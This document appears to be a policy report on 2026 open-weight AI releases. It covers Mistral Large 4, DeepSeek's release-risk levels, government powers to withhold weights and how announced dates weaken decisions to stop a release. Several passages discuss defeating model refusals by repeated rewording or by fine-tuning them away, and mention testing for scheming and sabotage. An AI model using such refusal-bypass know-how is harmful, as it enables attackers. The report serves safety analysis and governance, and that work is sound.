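| Meta's Muse Spark Open | None found | October 15 | None found | None found |
| Mistral Large 4 | On October 6: by the end of the month; the press reported October 27 | October 29 | Security firms, vetted partners and public authorities | None found |

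### Beam and Muse Spark Open

Reflection published Beam's weights 11 days after introducing the model, the same interval Moonshot had allowed for K3. Reflection had named only a month for the release, so it could have taken another two weeks for tests without breaking its promise.

Reflection had reasons to hurry. It had aimed to release its flagship model in early 2026. Before the launch, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave it only a 10% chance of publishing by October 15, with January 2027 as the middle estimate. FutureSearch also estimated that Reflection was spending roughly $150 million a month on rented computing power. A company already months late and spending at that rate would find another delay hard to announce.

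Reflection seems to have wanted someone to check its releases. Its *Member of Technical Staff*, an undated advertisement for a safety lead, describes the role as "a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases", responsible for confirming that each release meets the company's risk thresholds. The advertisement does not give the thresholds, and neither they nor any safety results for Beam seem to have been published. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone held the job in October, or whether that person could have overruled managers who wanted to launch.

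Even less is public about Muse Spark Open. Meta had published automated tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks for an earlier open-weight coding model, but no similar results are known for this one. If Meta promised no release date, this case can't show whether an evaluation finding can stop a release after its date is announced.

Neither model was likely to add much to what attackers could already do. According to figures Mistral published with its own weights, Beam scored 3% and Muse Spark Open 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 21% for K3 and 40% for GLM-5.3. The test doesn't measure biological risk, but the scores suggest that the two companies were taking a smaller risk with hacking than Mistral was.

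### Two days late, or on time

Mistral opened the preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on October 6 and wrote that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. Its *Changelog* (2026) had only "coming soon". The exact date, October 27, appeared in two press reports, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026).

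Mistral published on October 29, two days after the reported date but within the month it had promised. It does not appear to have explained the gap. If this was a delay, it was short, and an upload problem, a training run that finished late or a last safety check could have caused it.

The slip showed that a company can miss a reported release date with little consequence. Journalists covered the release as an ordinary launch, and Mistral could have waited until October 31 and still kept its written promise. But the delay was only two days, which is too short for a serious round of safety tests, and nobody knows how customers would have reacted to a two-week delay.

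Mistral announced that outsiders would test the model until the weights came out, but it attached no condition to the release and didn't say what it would do if they found something serious. Thinking Machines had at least made the release of Inkling-Small conditional on the completion of its tests.

### What the testers were given and what Mistral reported

Mistral's plan for outside testing was better than anything Moonshot had announced for K3. Cybersecurity companies, approved partners and public authorities would red-team the model under realistic conditions. They would get the same model as the public, but with lighter moderation and wider cyber capabilities, which was closer to what someone who downloaded the weights would have. The plan still fell short of a worst-case test, because some moderation would remain and Mistral did not mention asking anyone to fine-tune the model for attacks.

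Three weeks later, Mistral mostly reported how the testing had made the model more useful. Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), a Reuters report, cites the company as saying that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve performance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, adds that early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks. Mistral responded by adding two faster settings and making the slowest one 50% more efficient.

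Mistral wrote in its release post that security vendors had tested how well the model reproduces and patches software flaws. It quoted the American contractor Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 detected flaws about as well as other leading models. These findings are useful to buyers, but Mistral does not appear to have named the public authorities or published what the red-teamers tried, how far they got, or whether anyone advised against release.

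Thinking Machines gave more detail about the outside tests of its Inkling models. It named FAR.AI as the tester for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users. It also reported the testers' overall conclusion that the models added no meaningful risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, that their safeguards were not meaningfully weaker.

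On October 30, after Large 4's release, LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported that the French security company Orange Cyberdefense intended to test the model in depth. The company's findings could still help customers decide whether to use the model, but could no longer keep it from attackers.

The public results on the model's cyber risk are mixed. In the preview announcement, Mistral reported that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. The released version scored 51% on the Cyber Index, a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis that measures how well a model finds, reproduces and patches flaws. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling it "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Yet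 Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash at 57%.

If the standard is marginal risk, that chart is a better argument for publishing Large 4 than Stock's boast is. But finding and reproducing a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Mistral does not appear to have published anything like the two tests government evaluators ran on K3, which measured whether the model could build a working exploit or take over a network.

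### The 96.6% refusal rate

In Mistral's main published safety result, Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests, up from 95% for the preview. The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public collections, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Mistral called it the highest rate it had measured among open models. GLM-5.3 refused 87% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 51%.

K3 refused 94% of requests on the same measure, but its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network when the British and American institutes asked it to in July. This is most likely because the public collections contain many openly malicious requests, while a hacking task set up as a technical exercise looks much like ordinary security work. A high score on the collections is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to someone who describes an attack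 as a test of their own system.

Mistral has a particular difficulty here because it sells Large 4 to defenders who are tired of refusals. Its preview announcement complained that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on one test of reproducing and fixing software flaws because they refuse the task. Mistral wants Large 4 to help defenders and refuse attackers, but both may ask it to prove that a flaw is real. The difference is often whether they have permission to test the software, which the model can't check.

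Even a host should be cautious about the remaining 3.4%. If each rewording of a refused request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%). Real attempts are not independent, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. But a host can at least notice someone trying 20 times and close the account.

Someone with the weights doesn't need to try 20 times, because they can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines tested fine-tuned versions of its own models for this reason. The gain from 95% to 96.6% is good for people who use Large 4 unmodified, but a more useful measurement for a weight release would be how well the model can be used for attacks without its refusals.

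### The published model was not the previewed one

Mistral kept training Large 4 while outsiders were testing it. On the first day, Franzen reported that the company planned to use the preview to continue reinforcement learning and choose a final checkpoint, the saved version of the model it would publish. Three more weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41% and cut the amount of text it produced during the tasks by 30%. Stock said the gains showed "no signs of saturation" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*).

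Mistral published a more capable model than the one it had previewed. This is a modification as this report uses the term, but it has nothing to do with stopping a dangerous release.

A reassuring test of the preview doesn't show that the published version is safe, because the extra training improved the kind of skill that attacks depend on. General weaknesses, such as poor use of time, had limited gpt-oss in network attacks. Training that makes a model better at long command-line tasks may well reduce those weaknesses, even if nobody trains it to attack anything.

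Small improvements can also have a large effect on an attack with many steps. Suppose the preview has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack. It then finishes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If further training raises the chance to 88% per step, it finishes about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). These numbers are invented, but they show how red-teamers who see the preview fail most attempts in early October could badly underestimate the version released at the end of the month.

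The greater efficiency also helps attackers. If most of an attacker's bill is for the text the model produces, cutting that cost by 30% lets them make about 43% more attempts on the same budget. Stanciuc reports that Mistral also published a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Many more organisations can run that than can run K3.

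The published model may not have improved at every skill. Mistral had reported that the preview scored 82% on the test of reproducing and fixing flaws, which appears to be CyberGym-E2E. Stanciuc gives 79% for the published model on that test. The three-point drop may come from a change in the scoring, since LeMagIT mentions revised results from Artificial Analysis. Either way, a tester could not have predicted the new cyber score from the 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench.

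Tests of a preview can justify halting a release, even though they cannot clear a later version. If the red-teamers had seen the preview break into a well-defended network, Mistral should have assumed that the further-trained version could too, unless new tests showed otherwise.

### What retesting would take

Developers do not have to repeat every test after every change. OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, without adding biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI argued in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that its earlier worst-case estimates therefore still applied. That seems reasonable for a narrow change, although training on harmless material can also improve a model's general abilities. Mistral could not make the same argument, because it wrote that the extra training had brought "massive improvements"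 in coding and defensive cybersecurity.

A proper retest of Large 4 would have started by freezing the model, so that the tests ran on the exact weights Mistral meant to publish. Mistral did measure refusals and coding ability on the new version. It would also have needed to rerun the attack tests with refusals removed, and then repeat any malicious fine-tuning, because a better starting model can learn more from the same training. The red-teamers would have needed access to the final version. They could have saved time by returning to the attacks that had nearly worked on the preview, because a modest gain in skill was most likely to make those succeed.

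The tests would also have to be hard enough and large enough to detect a change. The preview had already solved about 37 of Cybench's 40 exercises, so even a much stronger model could solve only about three more. A harder test with 40 tasks could still be too small. If the true success rate rose from 28% to 41%, as on Terminal-Bench, a standard comparison of one run per version would detect the rise less than a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks and several attempts at each would reduce that number but take more computing time.

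Mistral left little time to test the final weights. It released them 23 days after the preview, and it describes three weeks of additional training. If that training began with the preview and lasted exactly 21 days, Mistral had two days left to test the result. It may have had longer, since "three weeks" is a round figure, and it may have given its testers newer versions during the training without announcing it.

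Mistral could instead have published the preview version in October, if the red-teamers had found nothing serious, and released the improved one after a second round of tests. Customers would still have had weights to download by the end of the month. But the preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% for GLM-5.3, so Mistral could not have advertised it as the best open-weight model for coding.

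## December 2026: company rules and state powers for withholding weights

Moonshot, Reflection and Mistral published weights in 2026 without telling the public what test result would have led them to withhold those weights. DeepSeek came closer to describing such a result on December 3, in a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It had earlier written that it publicly releases all its model weights, which amounted to promising to release future models before anyone had tested them.

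DeepSeek's new policy keeps the commitment to open weights but adds conditions. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (deceiving or persuading people on a large scale) and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Weight releases require separate approval and unfiltered tests, along with other conditions that depend on the model's capability.

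### Three levels of capability

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models available only through hosted access. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company does this separately for each risk area, so a model with an ordinary overall ranking can still reach the top level in biology.

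| Level | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

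A red-line analysis estimates how close a model comes to a danger that DeepSeek considers intolerable. The red lines follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by where the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities make the harm possible, according to 观察者网. At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages, the technology site 智东西 reports. The duty to consider stages is weak, since DeepSeek could meet it and still publish everything at once.

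If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could also halt the release permanently, but 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, expects the company to postpone and adjust a model that falls short.

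### One model through the levels

Suppose DeepSeek has promised a new model's weights for the end of the month, and its testers obtain these invented scores, where a higher score means more dangerous:

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 75 | 55 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 65 | 48 | L1 |
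| Loss of control | 30 | 60 | 30 | L2 |

DeepSeek might still host this model if its filters reduced the risk enough. The biology score matters most in deciding whether to release the weights. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment to set the red line and has no fixed number. If its experts put the line at 80, the model has a margin of 8 points, and the committee has to decide whether that is enough.

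The margin ought to depend on how far the tests could underestimate the danger. If an attacker could raise the model's score by 10 points by fine-tuning it on biology, a margin of 8 is too small. Press accounts of the policy describe tests with the hosted filters removed, but do not mention malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Without that test, DeepSeek could easily document a margin smaller than the gain an attacker would get from fine-tuning.

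The levels also shift as other companies release models. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 60 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model falls from L2 to L1 in that area, even though it hasn't changed. If a closed model scores 85 in biology, DeepSeek's model falls from L3 to L2 in that area. A developer with an L3 result could therefore wait a few months and face a less strict rule.

This is the problem of a rising baseline, and it is worst at L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis. If a careless rival published a model that scored 82 in biology, past the red line, DeepSeek could classify its own model with a score of 81 as L1. As a partial remedy, the policy requires DeepSeek's evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Someone inside the company could use that record to object, but it is unclear whether doing so could block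 an L1 release.

Even so, the policy would have improved on what Moonshot did in July. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model and worse than the closed ones, so the policy would have classed it as L2. Before publishing, Moonshot would have had to compare it with a red line and get a committee's approval, with the reasons recorded in writing. K3 might well have passed this review.

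### Late results and the ethics committee

The press accounts mention no rule about announced dates and no procedure for a finding that arrives after the committee has approved a release. DeepSeek plans to assess its models during training, at deployment and at major updates, and to follow outside research once the weights are public. A warning from an outside laboratory four days before the upload falls between these points. If DeepSeek had kept training the model during its preview, as Mistral did, it would also have to decide whether three more weeks of training counted as a major update.

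The late finding could still reach the committee, which receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. But a useful rule would also bar the release team from uploading anything until the committee had dealt with the finding. Without such a rule, the outcome would depend on whether somebody was willing to call a meeting that week.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The accounts give no voting rule. If each team had one vote and a simple majority decided, management and the model, product and operations teams could outvote the other three. Those four teams are also the most likely to have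 worked towards the announced date. DeepSeek does keep the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that release them, which helps protect the test results from commercial pressure but doesn't protect the committee's decision.

Outsiders would have little chance to check the safety margin before a release. DeepSeek keeps the record internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. It does promise that each model card will list the risk areas it tested, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for releasing the model. This would be more than Moonshot published about K3's safety. But the card comes out with the model, so a researcher who found a mistake in it could no longer prevent the release unless DeepSeek had published the card during a hosted preview.

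For now, outsiders cannot rely on the policy's wording. The summary disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and 观察者网 worked from copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or restored the document. It may have posted the summary too early, or wanted to reword it after developers worried that the company was giving up open weights. The rules may still apply inside the company, but DeepSeek could change or drop an unpublished rule without anyone noticing. Until the summary returns, it deserves about as much trust as the thresholds OpenAI would not disclose for gpt-oss.

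### What other developers have written

Companies revise these policies often, so the dates matter. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, ruled out releasing a model, openly or otherwise, if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta would restrict such a model to a small research team until it had reduced the risk. A leadership team made the final decision and could approve the release, require more safeguards or ask for further testing. That last option works well for a late finding that arrives before approval, but the framework provided much less for handling one that arrived afterwards.

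Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which applied to gpt-oss, releasing an existing model's weights was a change that could require a new assessment. The Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions. This is the clearest provision for reopening an approval in any of these policies, though the board would have to learn of the problem and act before the weights were uploaded.

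The gpt-oss release left open what OpenAI would do if a rival had already published something equally dangerous. In the same document, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in that case. It would first have to announce the change publicly, conclude that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

xAI (2025), which has published the weights of some of its Grok models, put numerical thresholds in its *Risk Management Framework*. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests before deployment. This is a sensible limit for a chatbot on xAI's own servers, but it does little for published weights. The framework also provided for shutting down a system temporarily in an emergency, which xAI can do only while it is the one running the system.

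Some Chinese developers have chosen to modify their models. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer, 观察者网 reports. Moonshot said the same about K3.1 Pro in October. A company that does this early enough can keep its release date, but the approach also needs the worst-case test that DeepSeek's policy seems to lack.

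### The European Union

A government could step in if a company ignored its own rules, and the European Union has the broadest written powers to do so. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

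A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A fine that large would hurt most startups, but one as highly valued as Moonshot might accept it to keep a promised release date.

Whether the Commission can act before publication depends on how the developer launches the model. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably cannot act on a model that has never left the laboratory. But hosted access counts as putting a model on the market, so once Europeans can use a preview, the Commission can investigate the model while its weights are still private. It could have done so during Mistral's 23-day preview of Large 4, but it has no such opportunity when a developer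 publishes the weights on the first day.

The Commission is unlikely to stop a release within days. The Act sets no minimum time for its investigations, so an urgent demand is legally possible, but officials would need access to the model, people to test it and evidence that could survive a legal challenge. In the four days between the K3 test results and the release of the weights, the Commission might have been able to request documents and warn the company, but any fine would have come much later.

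Many companies follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Signatories agree to put a model on the market only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They must explain this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Unlike DeepSeek, they therefore have to report their margin to someone outside the company. OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused and must show compliance in other ways.

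The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days (three weeks) later. A signatory on K3's 11-day schedule could have published its weights well before the AI Office received the complete report.

### The United States

American officials can test a model quickly but have little power to act on the results. The government's August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, as is the 30-day White House review that Moonshot did not enter. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the agency that contains CAISI can write testing standards but cannot make them binding. It predicts that cloud companies and large customers will adopt the standards first and that federal purchasing rules will follow. California requires large developers to publish a safety report when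 they deploy a new frontier model, but the state does not approve or refuse the release.

Deciding what to do with test results has sometimes taken longer than the testing. A former State Department official recalls in the article that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The two governments published their K3 results in a week, probably because the people in charge wanted an answer more than they had with R1.

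*Red Lines*, a policy report on Chinese AI, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. How useful that would be depends on which event counts as the release. If the 72 hours began with K3's hosted launch on July 16, the assessment would have been due by July 19, eight days before the weights came out, which might have been enough time to run some of the missing tests. If they began when the weights were published, the deadline would have come three days after publication, too late to prevent it.

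The Commerce Department has one strong power, a programme covering foreign information technology under which it could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. It used the programme in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. The car rule took about ten months from the first notice to the final text, so a new rule for AI models would come too late to stop a release days away. A hosting ban would also leave the weights online. It would affect K3 more than most models, because few people can run K3 themselves, but an attacker could still rent it from a host in another country.

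The government can also refuse to buy a model. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Such a restriction might make a developer more careful next time, but DeepSeek's weights were already public, and a company with no federal customers has little to lose.

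American officials can pressure an American developer more easily than a Chinese one, because they can call its managers and threaten its contracts. But none of these arrangements lets an official order the company to keep its weights private because of a bad test result. If CAISI found something alarming four days before an American release, it could tell the developer that same day, but the developer would still decide whether to release the weights.

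### China

The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company's release within days. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it can do so "through legal or other means". An official might only need to phone the company. Beijing allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 to be released, and Webster concludes from this that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk.

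That conclusion seems likely for K3, whose test results were public before the upload. It is less certain for GLM-5.2, because the US government published its evaluation three weeks after the weights came out. Officials may have judged that model safe enough or may not have looked at it closely. Nobody outside the government knows whether it has ever asked a company to delay a release.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open weights, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. The risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems a more plausible reason. If so, Beijing might care about findings like those the British and American testers reported, but its threshold would depend on the danger to China and might differ from others'.

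China's written rules mainly cover hosted services. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register it, and many must also pass a security assessment. Uploading weights to a foreign website does not in itself require either. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which an influential Chinese standards body issued in September 2025, addresses the spread of open-source models and their possible use for chemical and biological weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the framework is guidance and does not require developers to wait for a test before releasing a model.

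A draft from China's commerce and science ministries, dated October 16, 2026, could change this by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, while companies could still export technologies in the restricted category if they followed the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an API. The ministries, like DeepSeek, would therefore treat hosting a model and handing it over as separate decisions.

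Prior approval of this kind would make a fast response less important. The Commission would have to notice a late finding, investigate it and act before the upload, whereas a ministry that must approve the release can keep the weights private by withholding approval while officials read the results. The company would also have a good public explanation for missing its date.

However, Brand and Lambert report that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. If that provision survives and covers model weights, a Chinese developer could publish on schedule without any official reviewing its safety tests. The ministries could later remove automatic approval for the most capable models, which would give China a formal way to hold back a release before its announced date.

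## How an announced date changes the decision to stop

Outside China, a developer's managers usually decide whether to publish a model's weights. An announced date can make it harder for them to stop a release, because the company would have to break a public promise, and can leave testers less time to find a reason to stop. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for open-weight releases, so the calculations below use invented numbers.

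### The cost of breaking a promise

Suppose testers think a model has a probability *p* of causing serious harm once its weights are public. Let *H* be the size of that harm as the developer counts it, *c* the ordinary cost of waiting, such as lost sales, and *A* the extra cost of breaking a public promise. If waiting would prevent the harm, the developer should hold the release when

*p* × *H* > *c* + *A*.

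Let *H* be 1,000 and *c* be 10, in any unit. A developer that has announced nothing has an *A* of 0 and should wait if *p* is above 1%. If it has announced a date and missing that date would add a loss of 40, it should wait only if *p* is above 5%. Suppose the testers put the chance of serious harm at 3%. The expected harm is 30, which is more than 10 but less than 50. The finding therefore stops the unannounced release but not the announced one, although the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

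This assumes the developer counts all the harm. Most of it would fall on other people, such as the owners of hacked computers, and the developer might never have to compensate them. If the developer counts only a tenth of the harm, both thresholds rise tenfold.

| Share of the harm the developer counts | Threshold with no announced date | Threshold with an announced date |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (*H* = 1,000) | 1% | 5% |
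| A tenth (*H* = 100) | 10% | 50% |

A developer in the bottom row would publish after a 3% finding whether or not it had announced a date. If it had announced one, it would wait only if the testers thought serious harm was more likely than not.

Breaking a promise also hurts society less than it hurts the company. If customers leave for a competitor, the competitor gains the money the company loses. Society does lose something when a useful model arrives late. But even if users lost 10 from the delay on top of the developer's 10, the threshold for society would be about 2%, and a 3% finding would still justify waiting.

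People who judge releases by marginal risk can use the same formula, with *H* as the harm the release adds. If attackers could already do half the damage with another downloadable model, *H* falls to 500 and the thresholds in the top row double to 2% and 10%.

The loss from breaking the promise probably grows as the date approaches. Three weeks ahead, few partners have finished preparing, and a delay might add only 10 to the ordinary loss from waiting. The threshold is then 2%, so a 3% finding would stop the release. Four days ahead, the 5% threshold might apply, and the same finding would not stop it. Slow tests, such as trials with human volunteers, are especially affected because their results arrive when the loss from stopping is greatest.

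### Less time to test

An announced date can also do harm when the tests find nothing, because a clean result from a hurried test is weaker evidence of safety. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the tests never flag a safe one. Thorough tests catch 80% of the dangerous models. The other 20 pass along with the 900 safe ones, so 2.2% of the models that pass are dangerous (20 ÷ 920). If hurried tests catch only 40%, 60 dangerous models pass and the share rises to 6.3% (60 ÷ 960).

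In both cases the developer can truthfully announce that its tests found no serious problem. But a developer with a 5% threshold should publish after the thorough tests and wait after the hurried ones. It will miss this difference if it treats every clean result as permission to publish. A developer with no announced date and a 1% threshold should run better tests, if it has them, even after the thorough ones find nothing serious.

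Real tests do raise false alarms. Suppose 5% of the safe models fail. The thorough tests flag 80 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so an alarm is correct 64% of the time. The hurried tests flag 40 dangerous models and the same 45 safe ones, so an alarm is correct only 47% of the time. A manager who wants to keep the date would have a defensible reason to doubt the warning, and the testers would have little time to check it.

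A developer loses no testing time by announcing a release date if it chooses the date after working out how long its tests will take. Time can run short when marketing plans or a competitor's launch determine the date, or when the tests find something that takes longer to investigate than expected.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible decision

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem when they asked whether to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. In the classic paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the case for postponing an irreversible development is stronger when people can expect to learn more about its consequences. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible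 commitment. The argument holds even for a decision-maker who isn't unusually cautious and cares only about the average outcome.

The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose publishing them brings a benefit of 50 and, as in the earlier example, has a 3% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. Publishing today is then worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average, so a simple comparison of benefit and expected harm favours it. But suppose the developer can wait a month, at a loss of 10, for a test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. It would publish only if the model was safe, so waiting is worth 0.97 × 50 − 10 = 38.5 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though the developer will almost certainly end up publishing.

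If the developer has announced a date and missing it means a loss of 40, the value of waiting falls from 38.5 to −1.5, and publishing today again looks better than waiting.

The answer also changes if the developer only hosts the model. Suppose it could switch the model off quickly enough to limit the harm to 100. Launching today would then be worth 50 − 3 = 47, more than waiting for the test. The same evidence could therefore justify hosting a model but withholding its weights.

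Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the month's test would catch only 40% of dangerous models, waiting is worth 21.4 in this example, barely more than the 20 from publishing immediately. A developer that postpones a release without running new tests suffers the drawbacks of delay and gains little except more time for defenders to prepare.

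*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption is only partly true for open weights, because outsiders learn some things about a model by downloading it, as Irregular did with Kimi K3. This gives developers some reason to publish sooner, but the reason is weak if the model may be dangerous, because they can get much of the same information by lending the weights to a few trusted testers.

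### Hurried tests and drug reviews

The best-documented complaints about hurried AI testing concern OpenAI's hosted models. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to unnamed employees, the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

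The Financial Times published a broader report in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

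These accounts make it plausible that launch dates shorten tests. They are weaker evidence that the shorter tests were worse, because automation can speed up some of the work and neither report showed that OpenAI had missed a dangerous capability. Competition might have shortened the tests even without a fixed date.

Drug regulation provides quantitative evidence on the effect of deadlines. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and aims to finish each review by a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals became concentrated in the weeks before these deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

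| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1% of the other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5% of the deadline drugs were too. But the confidence interval would run from 1.3% to about 22%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the result a lot.

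The FDA disputed the study at once and said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs it approves at other times are a small and possibly unusual group, since some may have been so clearly good that reviewers finished early. The researchers corrected some of their data later in 2008 but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems.

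The argument resumed when Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up study in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They reran the analysis with cleaned data and additional variables. The safest conclusion is that deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals, but whether they also made the approved drugs more dangerous is still disputed.

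The FDA is only a loose comparison for an AI developer. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing to approve a drug, but a company that has promised to release weights by a set date can keep its promise only by publishing them. The company also profits from the release, while the FDA does not profit from approving a drug. Both differences suggest that a release date would put more pressure on an AI developer than a review deadline puts on the FDA.

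### Dates that companies break cheaply

The threshold calculation assigned a broken promise a loss of 40, four times the ordinary loss from waiting. The real loss sometimes seems to be close to zero. In August 2025 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI would make its model Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months", according to People Matters' *Elon Musk releases Grok 2.5 openly, Grok 3 slated for 2026*. In February 2026, after six months had passed without a release, somebody on X asked whether Grok 3 would become openly available, and Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

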